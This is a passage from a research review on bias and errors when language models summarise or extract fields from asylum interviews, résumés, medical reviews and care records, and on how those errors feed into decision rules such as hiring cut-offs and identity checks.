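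Three psychology researchers also read eight of the interviews in full and rated the summaries on a four-point scale. The larger Llama model's summaries averaged 3.33 for accuracy for white interviewees and 2.92 for Black interviewees. The smaller Llama's averaged 2.54 and 2.88, and Qwen's averaged 2.71 for both groups. These averages are weak evidence because they cover only four people of each race. The raters found racial stereotypes only in summaries of Black interviewees, in 21% of those by the larger Llama and by Qwen. They found gender stereotypes more often in summaries of men, which Subbiah and colleagues had not expected.

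The individual mistakes are more worrying than the averages. One model summarized a Black interviewee's account of having few good experiences with white people as "hatred for white people". Another summary left out a woman's long account of being molested as a child, perhaps because safety training makes models avoid the subject. Such an omission distorts the findings of a psychology study, but in an asylum interview or a claim for support, the missing passage could be the basis of the case. Subbiah and colleagues describe many of the statistical shifts as small and think some of the models may still be good enough for research.

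A summary can also leave out a protected attribute that the reader legitimately needs. Age is the clearest example, because a treatment that is safe at 40 may not be safe at 80 or at 8. In *LLMs Do Not See Age*, Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2025) took 44 published medical reviews, each about children, adults under 60 or older adults. They gave three models the abstracts of the studies each review covered, about 1,200 abstracts in all, and asked them to write the review's abstract. They then checked how many of the age descriptions in the published abstract also appeared in the model's version.

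| Share of age descriptions kept | Children | Adults | Older adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 84% | 81% | 92% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 97% | 78% | 98% |
| Longformer | 91% | 45% | 95% |

Older people did best here, which isn't what one would expect if the models were prejudiced against them. A likelier explanation is that models treat working-age adults as the default and so don't mention them. The paper's significance tests compare the models rather than the age groups, and each column has 14 or 15 reviews, so the pattern across each row is only suggestive.

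Telling the models which age group the studies covered did not reliably help. GPT-4.1 nano's figure for adults fell from 81% to 62%. Qwen's rose from 78% to 93%, but Qwen also added more age groups that the published review did not mention. For pipeline design, these results suggest copying age from the source record into its own field where a rule or a clinician needs it.

### Older news tests and newer models

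Much of the method in these studies comes from work on news articles. Julius Steen and Katja Markert swapped the names in news stories and checked whether summarising models dropped or invented people of one sex more than the other. They found that the models' choice of content was mostly neutral, with more bias in what the models made up. Rickman took the term "inclusion bias" from their work.

Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025), in *HALF*, reran the test on models from 2024 and 2025 and converted the results to a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is fairest. GPT-4.1 scored 0.30 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.43, while the far smaller Llama 3.2 3B scored 0.75. The converted scores do not show how large the differences in the summaries were, but their order suggests that a more capable model does not necessarily write fairer summaries. Mekky and colleagues also give summarisation their lowest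 weight for potential harm, because a reader can look up the news elsewhere, though they say that users should adjust the weights. Their reason for the low weight does not apply to a care applicant whose file the caseworker never opens.

The models in these summary studies all date from 2025 or earlier, so the results can't be applied to current flagship models. Medical audits from 2026 are related, but they test models that choose an outcome rather than condense a file. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) describes a test of emergency triage, the sorting of patients by urgency, that changes a patient's sex and first name but keeps the complaint, vital signs and medical history the same. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites triage audits in which such a swap changed the decision in 9.9% to 43.8% of cases, across five commercial models. These rates count changes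 in either direction, so they could reflect a consistent disadvantage for one sex (directional bias) or decisions that change with the patient's sex without either sex doing worse overall (symmetric instability).

### The Home Office's asylum summaries

The British Home Office uses its Asylum Case Summarisation tool daily to condense asylum interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more, into short summaries. Officials, rather than a points rule, decide the claims. The tool uses GPT-4o, according to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (2026), a report by Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation that campaigns against the tool. The Home Office has refused to release the prompt.

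The pilot ran in two decision-making units during 2024. Officials reported their own times for 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it. They spent 23 minutes (32%) less on each transcript with the tool, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72. In a survey with 26 usable responses, 77% thought the summary helped them understand a case quickly, but only 42% thought it contained the right amount of information. The summaries had no page references, so anyone who doubted a statement had to search the transcript for it.

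Technical specialists checked every summary before officials saw it and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. The Home Office then compared a sample of decisions made with and without the tool and found no difference in quality. This is reassuring about the summaries that passed the check, but the comparison did not test what happens when an official relies on one that failed.

The tool went live for all asylum caseworkers on 27 April 2026 without a specialist checking each summary. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports the results of later spot checks, taken from freedom of information replies. Specialists had checked 203 live summaries, of which 139 passed and 45 (22%) failed. The published figures do not give a result for the other 19. The Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries the tool produced, but Illingworth estimates about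 70,000 over four months, based on the department's average caseload. At that volume, specialists would have checked roughly three in every thousand.

The 22% and the pilot's 9% aren't directly comparable because the criteria changed. In the live checks, a summary fails if it isn't useful for getting oriented in the case or if it scores badly for factual consistency. The marking form also includes a score for relevance, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a poor relevance score cannot make a summary fail. This is an odd choice, because omission was the main fault in Gemma's summaries of women. Most of those summaries would have passed a consistency check, since "health complications" is consistent with delirium and a chest infection.

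Ministers reply that the summary is only an aid. When asked in Parliament how the department would keep faulty summaries away from caseworkers, the responsible minister at the time, Alex Norris (2026), answered in *Asylum* that officials are "required to read all evidence and case notes specific to the claimant". If they all do so carefully, a bad summary should do little damage. Illingworth objects that the 23 minutes saved are time spent reviewing the transcript, so the summary saves time only to the extent that it replaces reading. That goes a bit too far, because someone who already knows the outline of a story can read the full version faster, and officials in the pilot described the summary as a refresher. But a reader who starts from an outline may also skim the parts it doesn't mention. The pilot tested for this only by asking officials whether the summary had influenced them, and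 they said it had not.

Caseworkers are required to read everything, but *AI in Asylum Decisions*, a June 2026 briefing from Open Rights Group, points out that they have no duty to check the summary against the transcript. Applicants can't check it either, because the Home Office does not tell them about the tool or show them the summary. Norris also pointed to regular quality checks on interviews and decisions. According to the Asylum Information Database's *Regular procedure*, the National Audit Office reported that 42% of sampled decisions in the year to May 2025, before the tool arrived, had "significant or fail errors". With so many errors from other causes, a modest number of extra ones from bad summaries would be hard to spot.

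None of the published figures show whether the tool makes more errors for some groups than for others. The pilot evaluation does not break down its overall figure of 9% by nationality, sex or language, and neither did Norris when repeating it to an MP who asked about error rates in April. The Home Office reported that decisions made with and without the tool did not differ significantly for the most common nationality, but it did not compare errors in the summaries, and it said the pilot was too small to test all characteristics. Open Rights Group warns in *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) that summarising interviews with people whose first language is not English adds risks of inaccuracy and misinterpretation, so a breakdown of errors by language would be useful.

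Norris told Parliament that the department had completed an equality impact assessment, an official review of how a policy affects protected groups, before the pilots began. Mike Tapp, another Home Office minister, said in *Asylum* (2026) that the department was updating the assessment and intended to publish it after the rollout. It had still not published it by late October, according to Illingworth. By then the borders inspectorate was considering an inspection of the tools, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026), and the Home Office had promised to publish updated evaluations. Open Rights Group had also commissioned a *Legal Opinion on AI tools in the asylum process* (2026), which concluded that the department's use of the tools was probably unlawful.

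The spot checks done so far are too small to settle whether failure rates differ between groups, even if the Home Office published them in full. If a quarter of the 203 summaries concerned women, the failure rates for men and women would have to differ by about 13 percentage points to be statistically significant, given the overall rate of 22%. Most nationality and language groups would be far smaller. The Home Office could learn more by taking a few hundred transcripts, changing the applicant's stated sex or nationality where the story allows it, and summarising both versions. It would also need bilingual specialists to check summaries from different language groups against the interviews, because changing these details cannot reproduce how someone speaks through an interpreter.

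## Summaries of job applications

Résumés are easier to test than care notes or asylum interviews because a researcher can change the name at the top and leave every other word alone. Two teams have tested summaries this way on a large scale. Neither found that models consistently wrote much better summaries for one group than for another, but the second team found that changing the name could move an individual applicant above or below a cut-off.

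### Four names on the same résumé

For *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025), Seshadri, Chen and colleagues had a language model write 525 synthetic résumés for 22 professions, using real ones as templates. They made four copies of each résumé, with first names typical of Black women, Black men, white women and white men, and the same surname, Williams. In a second version, they added awards, clubs and volunteering to suit the supposed applicant. For example, Latoya Williams mentored at Black Girls Code and Heather Williams at Girls Who Code.

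Six models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, summarised each résumé in 100 or 200 words and commented on the applicant's suitability for a role. Seshadri and colleagues scored the summaries automatically for reading ease, reading time, positive tone, subjectivity and regard (how favourably a text portrays someone). For each measure and combination of settings, they tested whether the average score differed between Black and white names, or between men's and women's names. They ran 80 tests per model for race and 80 for sex.

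Differences were significant in up to 20% of the race tests and at most 3% of the sex tests. Mixtral 8x7B averaged 16.76% for race, while Cohere's Command-R showed no racial differences.

These figures are easy to misread as shares of summaries. An early version of the paper presented them that way, with lower figures of about 10% for race and 1% for sex. The published discussion still includes a warning that 20% of candidates could be "depicted in less preferable ways", which the figures don't justify. With hundreds of résumés, a test can detect a very small average difference, and the percentage doesn't show which group came out better. The 20% also comes from the résumés that differed in activities as well as names, so accurate summaries of them should differ a little.

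To check that their measures were relevant to hiring, Seshadri and colleagues showed six HR professionals 200 pairs of summaries with deliberate differences, such as whether they gave figures for the candidate's achievements. Four of the six preferred summaries with figures, and all five automatic measures detected the differences. The measures therefore detect differences that matter to recruiters, but the researchers did not ask them whether they noticed any difference between the summaries for Latoya and Heather.

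Averages can also hide changes to individual summaries. If changing Heather to Latoya made half the summaries warmer and the other half colder by the same amount, the average would not change and the test would find no effect. The near-zero result for sex means that the models didn't consistently favour men or women on these measures, but an applicant might still have got a different summary under another name.

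### Line breaks and shortlists

Seshadri and colleagues also tested an earlier step in hiring, in which software picks which résumés to summarise. The software uses an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers, and ranks résumés by how close their numbers are to those of the job advertisement. The researchers took the top five résumés for each advertisement and changed the name on each to suggest a different sex or race. On average, 45.75% of these résumés then dropped out of the top five.

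The control tests showed that almost any edit could cause such changes. A tester who had tried only names from different groups would have attributed them to severe discrimination by race or sex. Replacing a name with another from the same group, such as one white woman's name with another's, eliminated résumés at rates very similar to those for names from different groups. Ten random typos also disturbed the rankings, as did replacing line breaks with spaces, which removed 72.76% of the top five for Mistral's model.

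Mistral's model was biased towards men as well as fragile. Changing a man's name to a woman's removed 63.28% of the top five, while changing a woman's name to a man's removed only 27.93%. If the model were merely sensitive to edits, the two figures should have been much closer.

The researchers used these harmless edits as a control only for the rankings, so it is unclear how much a typo would have changed the summaries.

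### Nearly a million summaries

Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, looked for changes in individual summaries as well as in averages. They took career histories from a dataset based on anonymised real résumés and filled in the duties with sentences from O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. This gave them 1,073 résumés, most in five versions with different duties, for 5,118 versions in total. They paired each version with three real job advertisements.

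Each résumé then appeared under eight names, one for each combination of sex and racial or ethnic group (white, Black, Hispanic and Asian). GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 32B each summarised every résumé twice under each name, producing 5,118 × 3 × 8 × 4 × 2 = 982,656 summaries.

Each summary had to be exactly four sentences long. The first three had to describe the applicant's experience using only facts from the résumé, and the fourth had to explain how that experience suited the job. The models also had to write "the applicant" and "they" and leave out the name. No summary contained a surname or a gendered pronoun, and 99.6% omitted the first name, so a recruiter reading one could almost never have told which name was on the résumé.

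Nghiem and colleagues conclude that the factual sentences were largely stable. Average length differed by less than one word between groups, and the mix of analytical, managerial, technical and social tasks shifted by less than two percentage points. A fact-checking model rated most sentences as supported by the résumé, whichever name was on it.

Calling the factual sentences "stable" may be slightly too generous. The fact-checker tests whether a sentence is true to the résumé, but not whether the summary left out something better. In Rickman's study, Gemma's care summaries were also mostly accurate, yet some omitted a woman's diagnoses. The wording of the factual sentences also changed with the name. In both Llama's and Qwen's summaries, changing the name reduced the overlap in wording more than a rerun did. This extra reduction was about the same in the third and fourth sentences for Llama,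 and larger in the third for Qwen. Some of these changes are harmless paraphrase, but some could be a different choice of facts.

The researchers scored the fourth sentence with a classifier that rates "agency", meaning how far the text portrays someone as taking the initiative, from 0 to 1. To measure the noise floor, they first compared pairs of runs with the same name and found the score difference that only 5% of pairs exceeded. They then counted how often using a different name produced a larger difference.

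For Gemma, the rate was nearly 10% for the most affected pair of groups, about twice the rate for reruns. It was almost 9% for Llama, 7.5% for Qwen and 5.3% for GPT-4o mini. Most name changes made little difference to the score, so the effect came mainly from rare, large shifts.

GPT-4o mini wrote less consistently than Gemma despite its low figure, but changing the name had little effect. Its agency score moved by 0.079 on average when the same name was run again, and by about 0.081 when the name changed. Gemma's moved by 0.025 on a rerun and by up to 0.048 with a new name.

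One of the largest shifts occurred when Llama summarised the same résumé for a chief executive's job under different names. Under an Asian woman's name, the last sentence mentioned the ability to "direct staff, collaborate with the board, and communicate effectively with stakeholders". Under a Black man's name, it mentioned "staff management, organizational development, and fiscal accountability". The classifier scored the woman's version 0.08 for agency and the man's 0.90. Most readers would probably see a smaller gap, but if the next step searched for financial responsibility, only the man's version would match.

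### From the summary to a cut-off

Nghiem and colleagues then had two models, GPT-4o mini and Gemma, act as hiring managers and score each applicant's fit for the job from 1 to 10. They used Gemma's summaries of 5,000 applications, with each application summarized under all eight names. The models scored either the original résumé with its name, the evaluative sentence alone, or the full four-sentence summary. An employer could then apply a rule to the score, such as interviewing everyone who gets at least 6.

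To measure how often the name would change the result, the researchers calculated a flip rate. If *k* of an applicant's eight versions reach the cut-off, the other 8 − *k* miss it. The flip rate is the share of all 28 possible pairs of versions in which one passes and the other fails:

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{k(8-k)}{28}$$

Suppose the eight versions score 6, 6, 7, 5, 6, 6, 5 and 6, and the cut-off is 6. Six pass and two fail, so the flip rate is 6 × 2 ÷ 28, or 43%. The rate is zero when all eight get the same result and peaks at 57% when four pass and four fail. The table gives the average flip rate over all 5,000 applications at a cut-off of 6, and the share of applications whose highest and lowest scores were at least two points apart.

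| Judge and measure | Résumé | Evaluative sentence | Full summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, flip rate | 5.6% | 8.8% | 4.4% |
| Gemma, flip rate | 2.9% | 10.2% | 4.4% |
| GPT-4o mini, scores two or more points apart | 5.4% | 14.0% | 5.9% |
| Gemma, scores two or more points apart | 8.1% | 20.6% | 8.3% |

A flip rate of 8.8% implies that between 15% and 35% of the applications had at least one name that changed the result, depending on how evenly the eight versions split.

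Compared with the résumé, the full summary produced fewer flips when GPT-4o mini was the judge and more when Gemma was. The factual sentences seem to have partly steadied the scores. In the tenth of applications where the evaluative sentence varied most in agency, GPT-4o mini's scores differed by two or more points in 33.9% of cases when it read that sentence alone, 15.2% when it read the full summary and 7.2% when it read the résumé. Nghiem and colleagues suggest separating the facts from the evaluation, which seems sensible, but they did not test the three factual sentences on their own.

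The flip rates are not perfectly comparable, because the summaries also raised everyone's scores. GPT-4o mini's average score was about 5.6 for résumés, 6.3 for the evaluative sentence and 7.0 for the full summary, so a cut-off of 6 was closer to the average for some versions than for others. The two-point differences avoid this problem and also show that the evaluative sentence was much less stable than the résumé or the full summary.

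More seriously, nobody measured how often these pass-or-fail results flip when the name stays the same. In 72% to 88% of the cases where a new name caused an unusually large shift in the evaluative sentence, a rerun with the name unchanged caused one too. Repeated runs could therefore serve as an easy warning sign, but the overlap suggests that some of the flips had nothing to do with the name.

### Directional bias and symmetric instability

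When GPT-4o mini scored the résumés themselves, it showed directional bias, giving Black and Hispanic women an average of 5.66 and white men 5.50. The gap between the highest and lowest groups shrank from 0.17 points to 0.04 with the evaluative sentence and to 0.02 with the full summary, probably because the summaries left out the name, so the judge could no longer use it to identify the applicant. The Dutch study of masked summaries found much the same.

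The remaining effect was mostly symmetric instability, in which results change with the name but no group consistently gains. However, there were two tiny but significant group differences, for competence and agency, when GPT-4o mini judged the evaluative sentence. Both appear in the paper's detailed results, although its text reports no significant differences for these judgments.

The two problems can occur separately, as Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, show with 14 models. They skipped the summary and asked each model directly whether to invite an applicant to a telephone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of profiles that were identical except for a typically Black or white name. These are four of the results:

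| Model and year | Yes only with the white name | Yes only with the Black name | Share of pairs that changed | Gap in "yes" rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, 2023 | 953 | 443 | 5.8% | 2.12, favouring white names |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 2024 | 1,460 | 2,183 | 15.2% | 3.01, favouring Black names |
| Gemma 4 31B, 2026 | 193 | 354 | 2.3% | 0.67, favouring Black names |
| GPT-5.4 mini, 2026 | 871 | 904 | 7.4% | 0.14, not significant |

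GPT-5.4 mini answered yes for about 78% of applicants whether their names were Black or white, so its adverse impact ratio is almost exactly 1 and it would pass any comparison of group totals. Yet the name changed its answer for one applicant in 14. Gemma 4 showed a small but significant bias towards Black names, though the name changed its answers less than a third as often. An employer who checked only the ratio would prefer GPT-5.4 mini, even though applicants' results would depend less on their names with Gemma 4.

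### Discrimination or arbitrariness?

Nghiem and colleagues argue that symmetric instability violates counterfactual fairness, because changing only the name changes the score. Suppose a woman misses the cut-off as Ms Washington but would have reached it as Ms Schwartz. If fairness is owed to individuals, equal totals don't show whether she was treated fairly, because the model's opposite mistake with someone else does not help her.

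However, the argument assumes that race made the difference. If another Black woman's name would have been just as likely to change her result, the model is erratic, but it isn't treating her differently because she is Black. Most of the changes in Seshadri and colleagues' rankings seem to have been of this kind.

Nghiem and colleagues have some evidence that race matters, since large shifts were more common between names of different races than between names of the same race. But they gave everyone in a racial group the same surname, such as Washington for Black applicants and Schwartz for white ones. Changing the race therefore changed both the first name and the surname, while changing only the sex changed just the first name. The larger edit might have caused larger shifts regardless of the race the names suggested. Comparing two names of the same race and sex would have helped to settle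 this, but neither Nghiem and colleagues nor Gao and colleagues did so. Gao and colleagues also did not rerun the same profile. Until someone compares names within a group, it is safer to call these results "arbitrary".

Arbitrariness is still a good reason to object. Nghiem and colleagues cite Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman, who argue that systematic arbitrary exclusion is harmful even if it doesn't single out a group. A recruiter who rejects an applicant on a whim denies them one job, but if hundreds of employers use the same model, set to give the most repeatable answers, all of them could reject the same applicant for no good reason. Hiring law may draw the line between bias and bad luck differently, but either way, a score that depends on an irrelevant detail is a poor way for an employer to judge who can do the job.

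The distinction also affects the remedy. Deleting the name before the model reads the résumé would stop the name from influencing the summary, but the model could still give the same anonymous applicant a 5 on one run and a 6 on the next.

### Newer models and real applicants

Both summary experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, and the results may not hold for current ones. The closest evidence on newer models is Gao and colleagues' audit, which runs to April 2026 but doesn't include summaries. In that audit, only GPT-3.5 Turbo significantly favoured white applicants. All 13 later models either favoured Black applicants or showed no significant difference. If the direction of bias can change between model generations, an employer can't assume that the results of testing a summariser in 2024 apply to its replacement.

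Language models did all the scoring in Nghiem and colleagues' simulation, and no recruiter read the summaries. In half of the comparisons, Gemma scored its own summaries. A person might skim past a stock phrase such as "aligns well with the role" that moves a model's score by a point. The résumés were also unusually uniform, since all the applicants had a bachelor's degree and their duties were copied word for word from the same government database. Real applicants choose their own words, and men and women may describe the same job differently.

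In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to such differences by adding names, titles, pronouns and a few descriptive phrases to 2,484 anonymised résumés. The phrases followed gender stereotypes, with words such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. Five models, most of them also fairly old, then wrote short recommendations. They described the women with more words for warmth and fewer for agency, largely because they repeated or echoed the résumés. When the researchers gave 300 résumés identical descriptions and changed only the name, title and pronouns, the recommendations rarely differed significantly, which suggests that a model can pass on stereotyped language without adding much of its own.

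The same models also estimated a salary for each applicant. These estimates did vary with the name, title and pronouns, even when the descriptions were identical. When the prompt cast the model as an ordinary recruiter, three of the four models tested gave the man's version a higher estimate. When the role was a senior HR expert with fairness training, one did. An employer who checked only the wording of the recommendations could have missed the difference, but a rule that uses the salary field would carry it directly into the decision.

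## Extracting fields and mapping them to standard categories

In most pipelines, the model fills in a whole form rather than a single value such as a salary estimate. For each field, it must find the answer in the document, infer it or leave the field blank.

### How a model fills in a form

The form starts as a schema, a list of fields and the kind of value each accepts, such as a date or one of five levels. Colakoglu, Solmaz and Fürst (2025) describe the usual steps in *Problem Solved?*. Software turns the document into plain text and splits it into chunks if it is too long. For each chunk, it builds a prompt from an instruction, the schema and the text, and the model replies with a value for each field. Ordinary code then discards any reply it can't parse, combines the values from different chunks, and puts dates and names into a standard format.

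Values can go missing at several of these points. When Colakoglu and colleagues cut the maximum chunk size from 2,048 tokens to 1,024, the average score fell from 0.650 to 0.591, where 1 is perfect, because the models had too little context. Long files are the most likely to need splitting, and in health and social care many of the longest probably belong to disabled people.

The hardest fields are those that the document doesn't cover. Mrs Smith's form might also have a field for "lives alone", even though the social worker wrote nothing about her household. If the schema accepts only yes or no, the model has to pick the likelier answer with little evidence except her age and sex. Many women of 87 are widows, so it may well enter "yes" for Mrs Smith and "no" for a Mr Smith of the same age. Such guesses might be right more often than not, but the rule would treat the value as a fact about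 Mrs Smith, even though the model inferred it from what is common among women of her age.

A schema that accepts "unknown" doesn't force the model to guess, although models can return "unknown" more often for some groups, as they did in the voter study. A rule can still send an "unknown" to a caseworker, but it can't do the same with a guess because a guess looks exactly like a value copied from the note.

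Johary and colleagues are mostly careful about this in their résumé prompt. They forbid the model to invent a month when the résumé gives only a year, and they exclude soft skills to reduce the risk that the model will make some up. However, the listed options for language level, which run from "basic" to "native", and those for degree level don't include a dash for missing information. A general instruction elsewhere does allow one, so the model has to infer which applies. An applicant who writes only "French" might come out as basic or fluent, and in a pipeline that left names in, the name could easily determine which.

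### The employment gap

Even if the model fills in every field correctly, a schema can create a proxy for a protected attribute, because whoever writes it decides which facts a rule can use. For example, an employer that only wants people with up-to-date skills might add a field for the longest employment gap to its recruitment form and reject anyone with a gap of more than 12 months. Women take most of the long parental leave, and serious illness can also keep people out of work for a year or more, so the rule will tend to reject women and disabled people more often than other applicants. A rule based on months of relevant experience would also count the leave against a mother, but she could make up for it with earlier experience, which the gap rule ignores.

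Extraction can also produce a gap in a job that never ended. Suppose an account manager worked for one employer from January 2018 to June 2023 and took 13 months of maternity leave along the way. If she lists the job as one period, she has no gap. If she is more precise and writes "January 2018 – February 2020 and April 2021 – June 2023", the outcome depends on the prompt. Johary and colleagues tell the model to split any entry with disjoint dates into separate entries, which would turn her job into two. Their cleaning software rejoins such entries only if they are no more than one quarter apart. A program that calculated gaps from the result would then do this:

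```
longest_gap = 13 months
if longest_gap > 12: reject
```

Rounding dates can cause a similar problem. Johary and colleagues convert all dates to quarters, and some incomplete dates default to the first quarter. If software also does this to a year with no month, someone who lists "2017–2019" and "2020–2023" will seem to have been out of work for nine months of 2019, even if they changed jobs over the New Year.

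Preprocessing may remove a parent's explanation for an employment gap. In *Are Emily and Greg Still More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Veldanda, Grob and colleagues (2023) took 334 résumés from IT, teaching and construction, made versions of each with typically Black and typically white names of both sexes, and added a sentence about two years of parental leave. GPT-3.5's summaries mentioned the leave in 22.5% to 64.7% of cases, depending on the job and the name. They mentioned it more often for white names in all six comparisons between applicants of the same sex in the same field, with overall rates of about 45% for white names and 36% for Black names. If a summary keeps the dates of the last job but omits the leave, the form will show an unexplained two-year gap.

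The same study asked models whether each résumé suited its job category. An early version of Claude wrongly answered "no" significantly more often for women whose résumés contained the leave statement. The effect almost disappeared when Claude read summaries of the résumés instead, even those that still included the leave. These models are long out of date, but a model may still give less weight to a gap in one setting than in another, whereas a fixed 12-month cut-off rejects every applicant with a 13-month gap.

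### Adding race and sex to the text

Guevara, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested extraction more directly in *Large language models to identify social determinants of health*. They wanted to find patients' social circumstances in hospital notes, under six headings: employment, housing, transport, parental status, relationships and social support. A clinic could use such labels in a rule, for example to offer a lift to anyone with a transport problem. The researchers added words for race or ethnicity and sex to artificial sentences about these subjects and counted how often a model's label changed.

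Google's Flan-T5, which had been trained for the task, changed its labels in 14.3% of pairs, compared with 21.5% for ChatGPT, which had not. When the models only had to flag problems, such as having no transport, the rates were 9.9% for Flan-T5 and 18.2% for ChatGPT. In the broader task, ChatGPT changed its labels significantly more often when the added words described a woman than when they described a man. No other difference between groups was significant.

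Social support was ChatGPT's least stable label in the broader task, changing in 27 of 48 pairs. Deciding whether a daughter who visits on Sundays counts as support takes judgement, so a small change in the sentence is more likely to alter the answer.

These figures don't directly measure discrimination, because each pair compares a sentence that mentions a group with one that mentions none. Adding any words might change a label, and the comparison has no control that adds neutral words, such as the day of the appointment. The rates do show that the labels were sensitive to small changes in wording. Doing without extraction also has a drawback, because the best models in the study identified 45 of 48 patients with adverse social circumstances, while the diagnosis codes in the hospital's records identified one.

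Newer models still change their answers when a person's apparent sex or ethnicity changes. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2026) tested 18 models on yes-or-no questions about 3,000 real call-centre transcripts, such as whether the agent greeted the customer. Each answer is in effect a field that employers can use to score their staff. Changing the agent's apparent sex altered 6.8% of answers on average. Changing the agent's name to one from a different ethnic group altered 6.0%, rising to 9.7% when the agent also used some of that group's language, such as a few words of Spanish. Telling the models to be fair helped only modestly.

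Rates like these add up over a form. If each of ten answers had an independent 6.8% chance of changing, about half of all forms would have at least one changed answer. The rates include changes in both directions and any that would have occurred on a rerun with the same name, so the name may account for only some of the changes.

Information about the agent's past performance had more effect than names did, changing up to 16.4% of answers. Casework files often contain earlier assessments, so a model that reads an old refusal alongside a new letter might fill in the new form less generously, even if the letter describes a different situation.

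### Unusual names

Language models recognise some names much less reliably than others. In *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2026) collected more than 12,000 real names that are one letter away from the name of something else, such as Albanir (Albania), Versache (Versace) and Adomite (adamite, a mineral). They put each name into short passages that would make sense whether it referred to a person or a thing, and asked 12 language models to pick out the personal information. They also tested 200 of the most popular American first names for comparison. The table gives the share of names that four of the systems recognised.

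| System | Popular names | Similar to a place | Similar to an organisation | Similar to a mineral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.6% | 98% | 65% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.3% | 97% | 68% | 47% |
| GPT-5 | 97.4% | 87% | 59% | 12% |
| Flair | 96.5% | 93% | 83% | 41% |

Flair is an older, specialised program, so the problem is not unique to large language models. People also had trouble with a set of names that models often missed. In a survey, 204 volunteers recognised about two-thirds of them, compared with 97% of popular names.

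The passages were deliberately ambiguous, and a model would surely do better with a name printed next to the word "Name". Pham and colleagues also didn't sort the names by ethnicity. But a name rare in American records may be common elsewhere (Albanir is Brazilian), so these errors could easily affect people with foreign backgrounds more often. The researchers warn that such errors could cause problems in identity checks and hiring.

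A model can also recognise a name and then change it. Colakoglu and colleagues noticed "overcorrection" even in the labels of fields, with models returning "file date" when the schema specified "file_date". That does little damage, because the software knows the right label and can restore it. It has no such list for applicants. Danial, for example, is a normal spelling in Iran and Malaysia, but Daniel is far more common in English text. Suppose a model reads Danial Rahman's passport and enters "Daniel Rahman", and an identity rule then compares this with his application:

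```
if passport_name != application_name: reject
```

The rule rejects Danial, whereas an applicant called Daniel would have passed.

The usual accuracy tests might miss this mistake. One scoring method in Colakoglu and colleagues' test suite counts a value as correct if it is more than 80% similar to the right answer. Danial and Daniel are 83% similar, so this method would mark the extraction as correct even though the identity rule would still reject him. None of these studies measured how often models change a name while copying it into a form, so the size of the risk is unknown.

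Some speech systems deliberately correct their transcripts. *RECOVER* (Kumar and Sachdeva, 2026) uses a language model to correct names and technical terms, for example by changing "citeva" to the company name "Cytiva". Because models tend to overcorrect, the system allows a replacement only if it is on a list of known terms and is at least 50% similar to the original. If the list contained Daniel but not Danial, changing Danial to Daniel would pass that test, and only a second check by a language model could stop it. On recordings of company earnings calls, correction raised the share of listed terms that the transcript captured from 79.0% to 87.4%. But the share of terms in the transcript that were right fell from 92.7% to 89.8%, so it also introduced some errors.

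### From conversation to care record

Speech recognition can also lose words before the language model reads the transcript. In Kumar and Sachdeva's tests, OpenAI's Whisper captured 84% of medical terms without correction. If a word is missing from the transcript, a later step that reads only the transcript is unlikely to restore it.

Such errors can now reach official forms quite directly. *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (Meers, Leishman and Salter, 2026) reports that dozens of English local authorities are trying out tools that record care assessments, transcribe them and summarise them into standard templates. *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a test on simulated consultations in which medical note-taking tools made an average of 13.9 transcription errors per note. About a fifth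 of these errors, or between two and three per note, carried over into the note itself.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, studied these tools in social work during 2025. It carried out 39 interviews, mostly with social workers, across 17 local authorities in England and Scotland. The social workers were largely enthusiastic. Some had halved the time they spent producing documents, while others saved only two or three minutes here and there, as one of the institute's researchers explained in CELCIS's *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*

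Social workers had also caught serious mistakes. In *Scribe and prejudice?*, Parker (2026), an associate director at the institute, describes errors ranging from "gibberish" around names to false reports of suicidal thoughts. A false report of suicidal thoughts could immediately put a person in the wrong risk category. CASCAIDr (2026), an advice organisation for adult social care, reports that the study also found problems with accents and dialects, and records that sounded more formal and clinical than the conversation. Some social workers checked the output for a few minutes and others for hours.

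Interviews can't establish how common these errors are or whether they affect some groups more than others. Parker points out that councils have no detailed information on how the tools compare for bias or accuracy. She adds that a social worker would find a slight but persistent gender bias in summaries harder to spot than a plain mistake. Each record might look reasonable, and the social worker never sees the version the tool would have written for a man. But she accepts that the tools might produce records at least as good as those of an overstretched social worker.

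### Stigmatising language

Editing doesn't always make an AI-drafted note fairer, but human review is the usual safeguard. In Dumfries and Galloway, for instance, staff must edit every AI-drafted note before it enters the record.

Zhou and colleagues compared 66,297 sections of AI-drafted medical notes from clinics at the University of California, Irvine, with the versions clinicians signed off. They searched for 251 potentially stigmatising terms that can convey blame or doubt, such as "refused" and "poor historian" (a patient who gives an unreliable account). At least one term appeared in 21.4% of the drafts and 24.0% of the final sections. Clinicians removed 4,014 instances of these terms and added 7,253.

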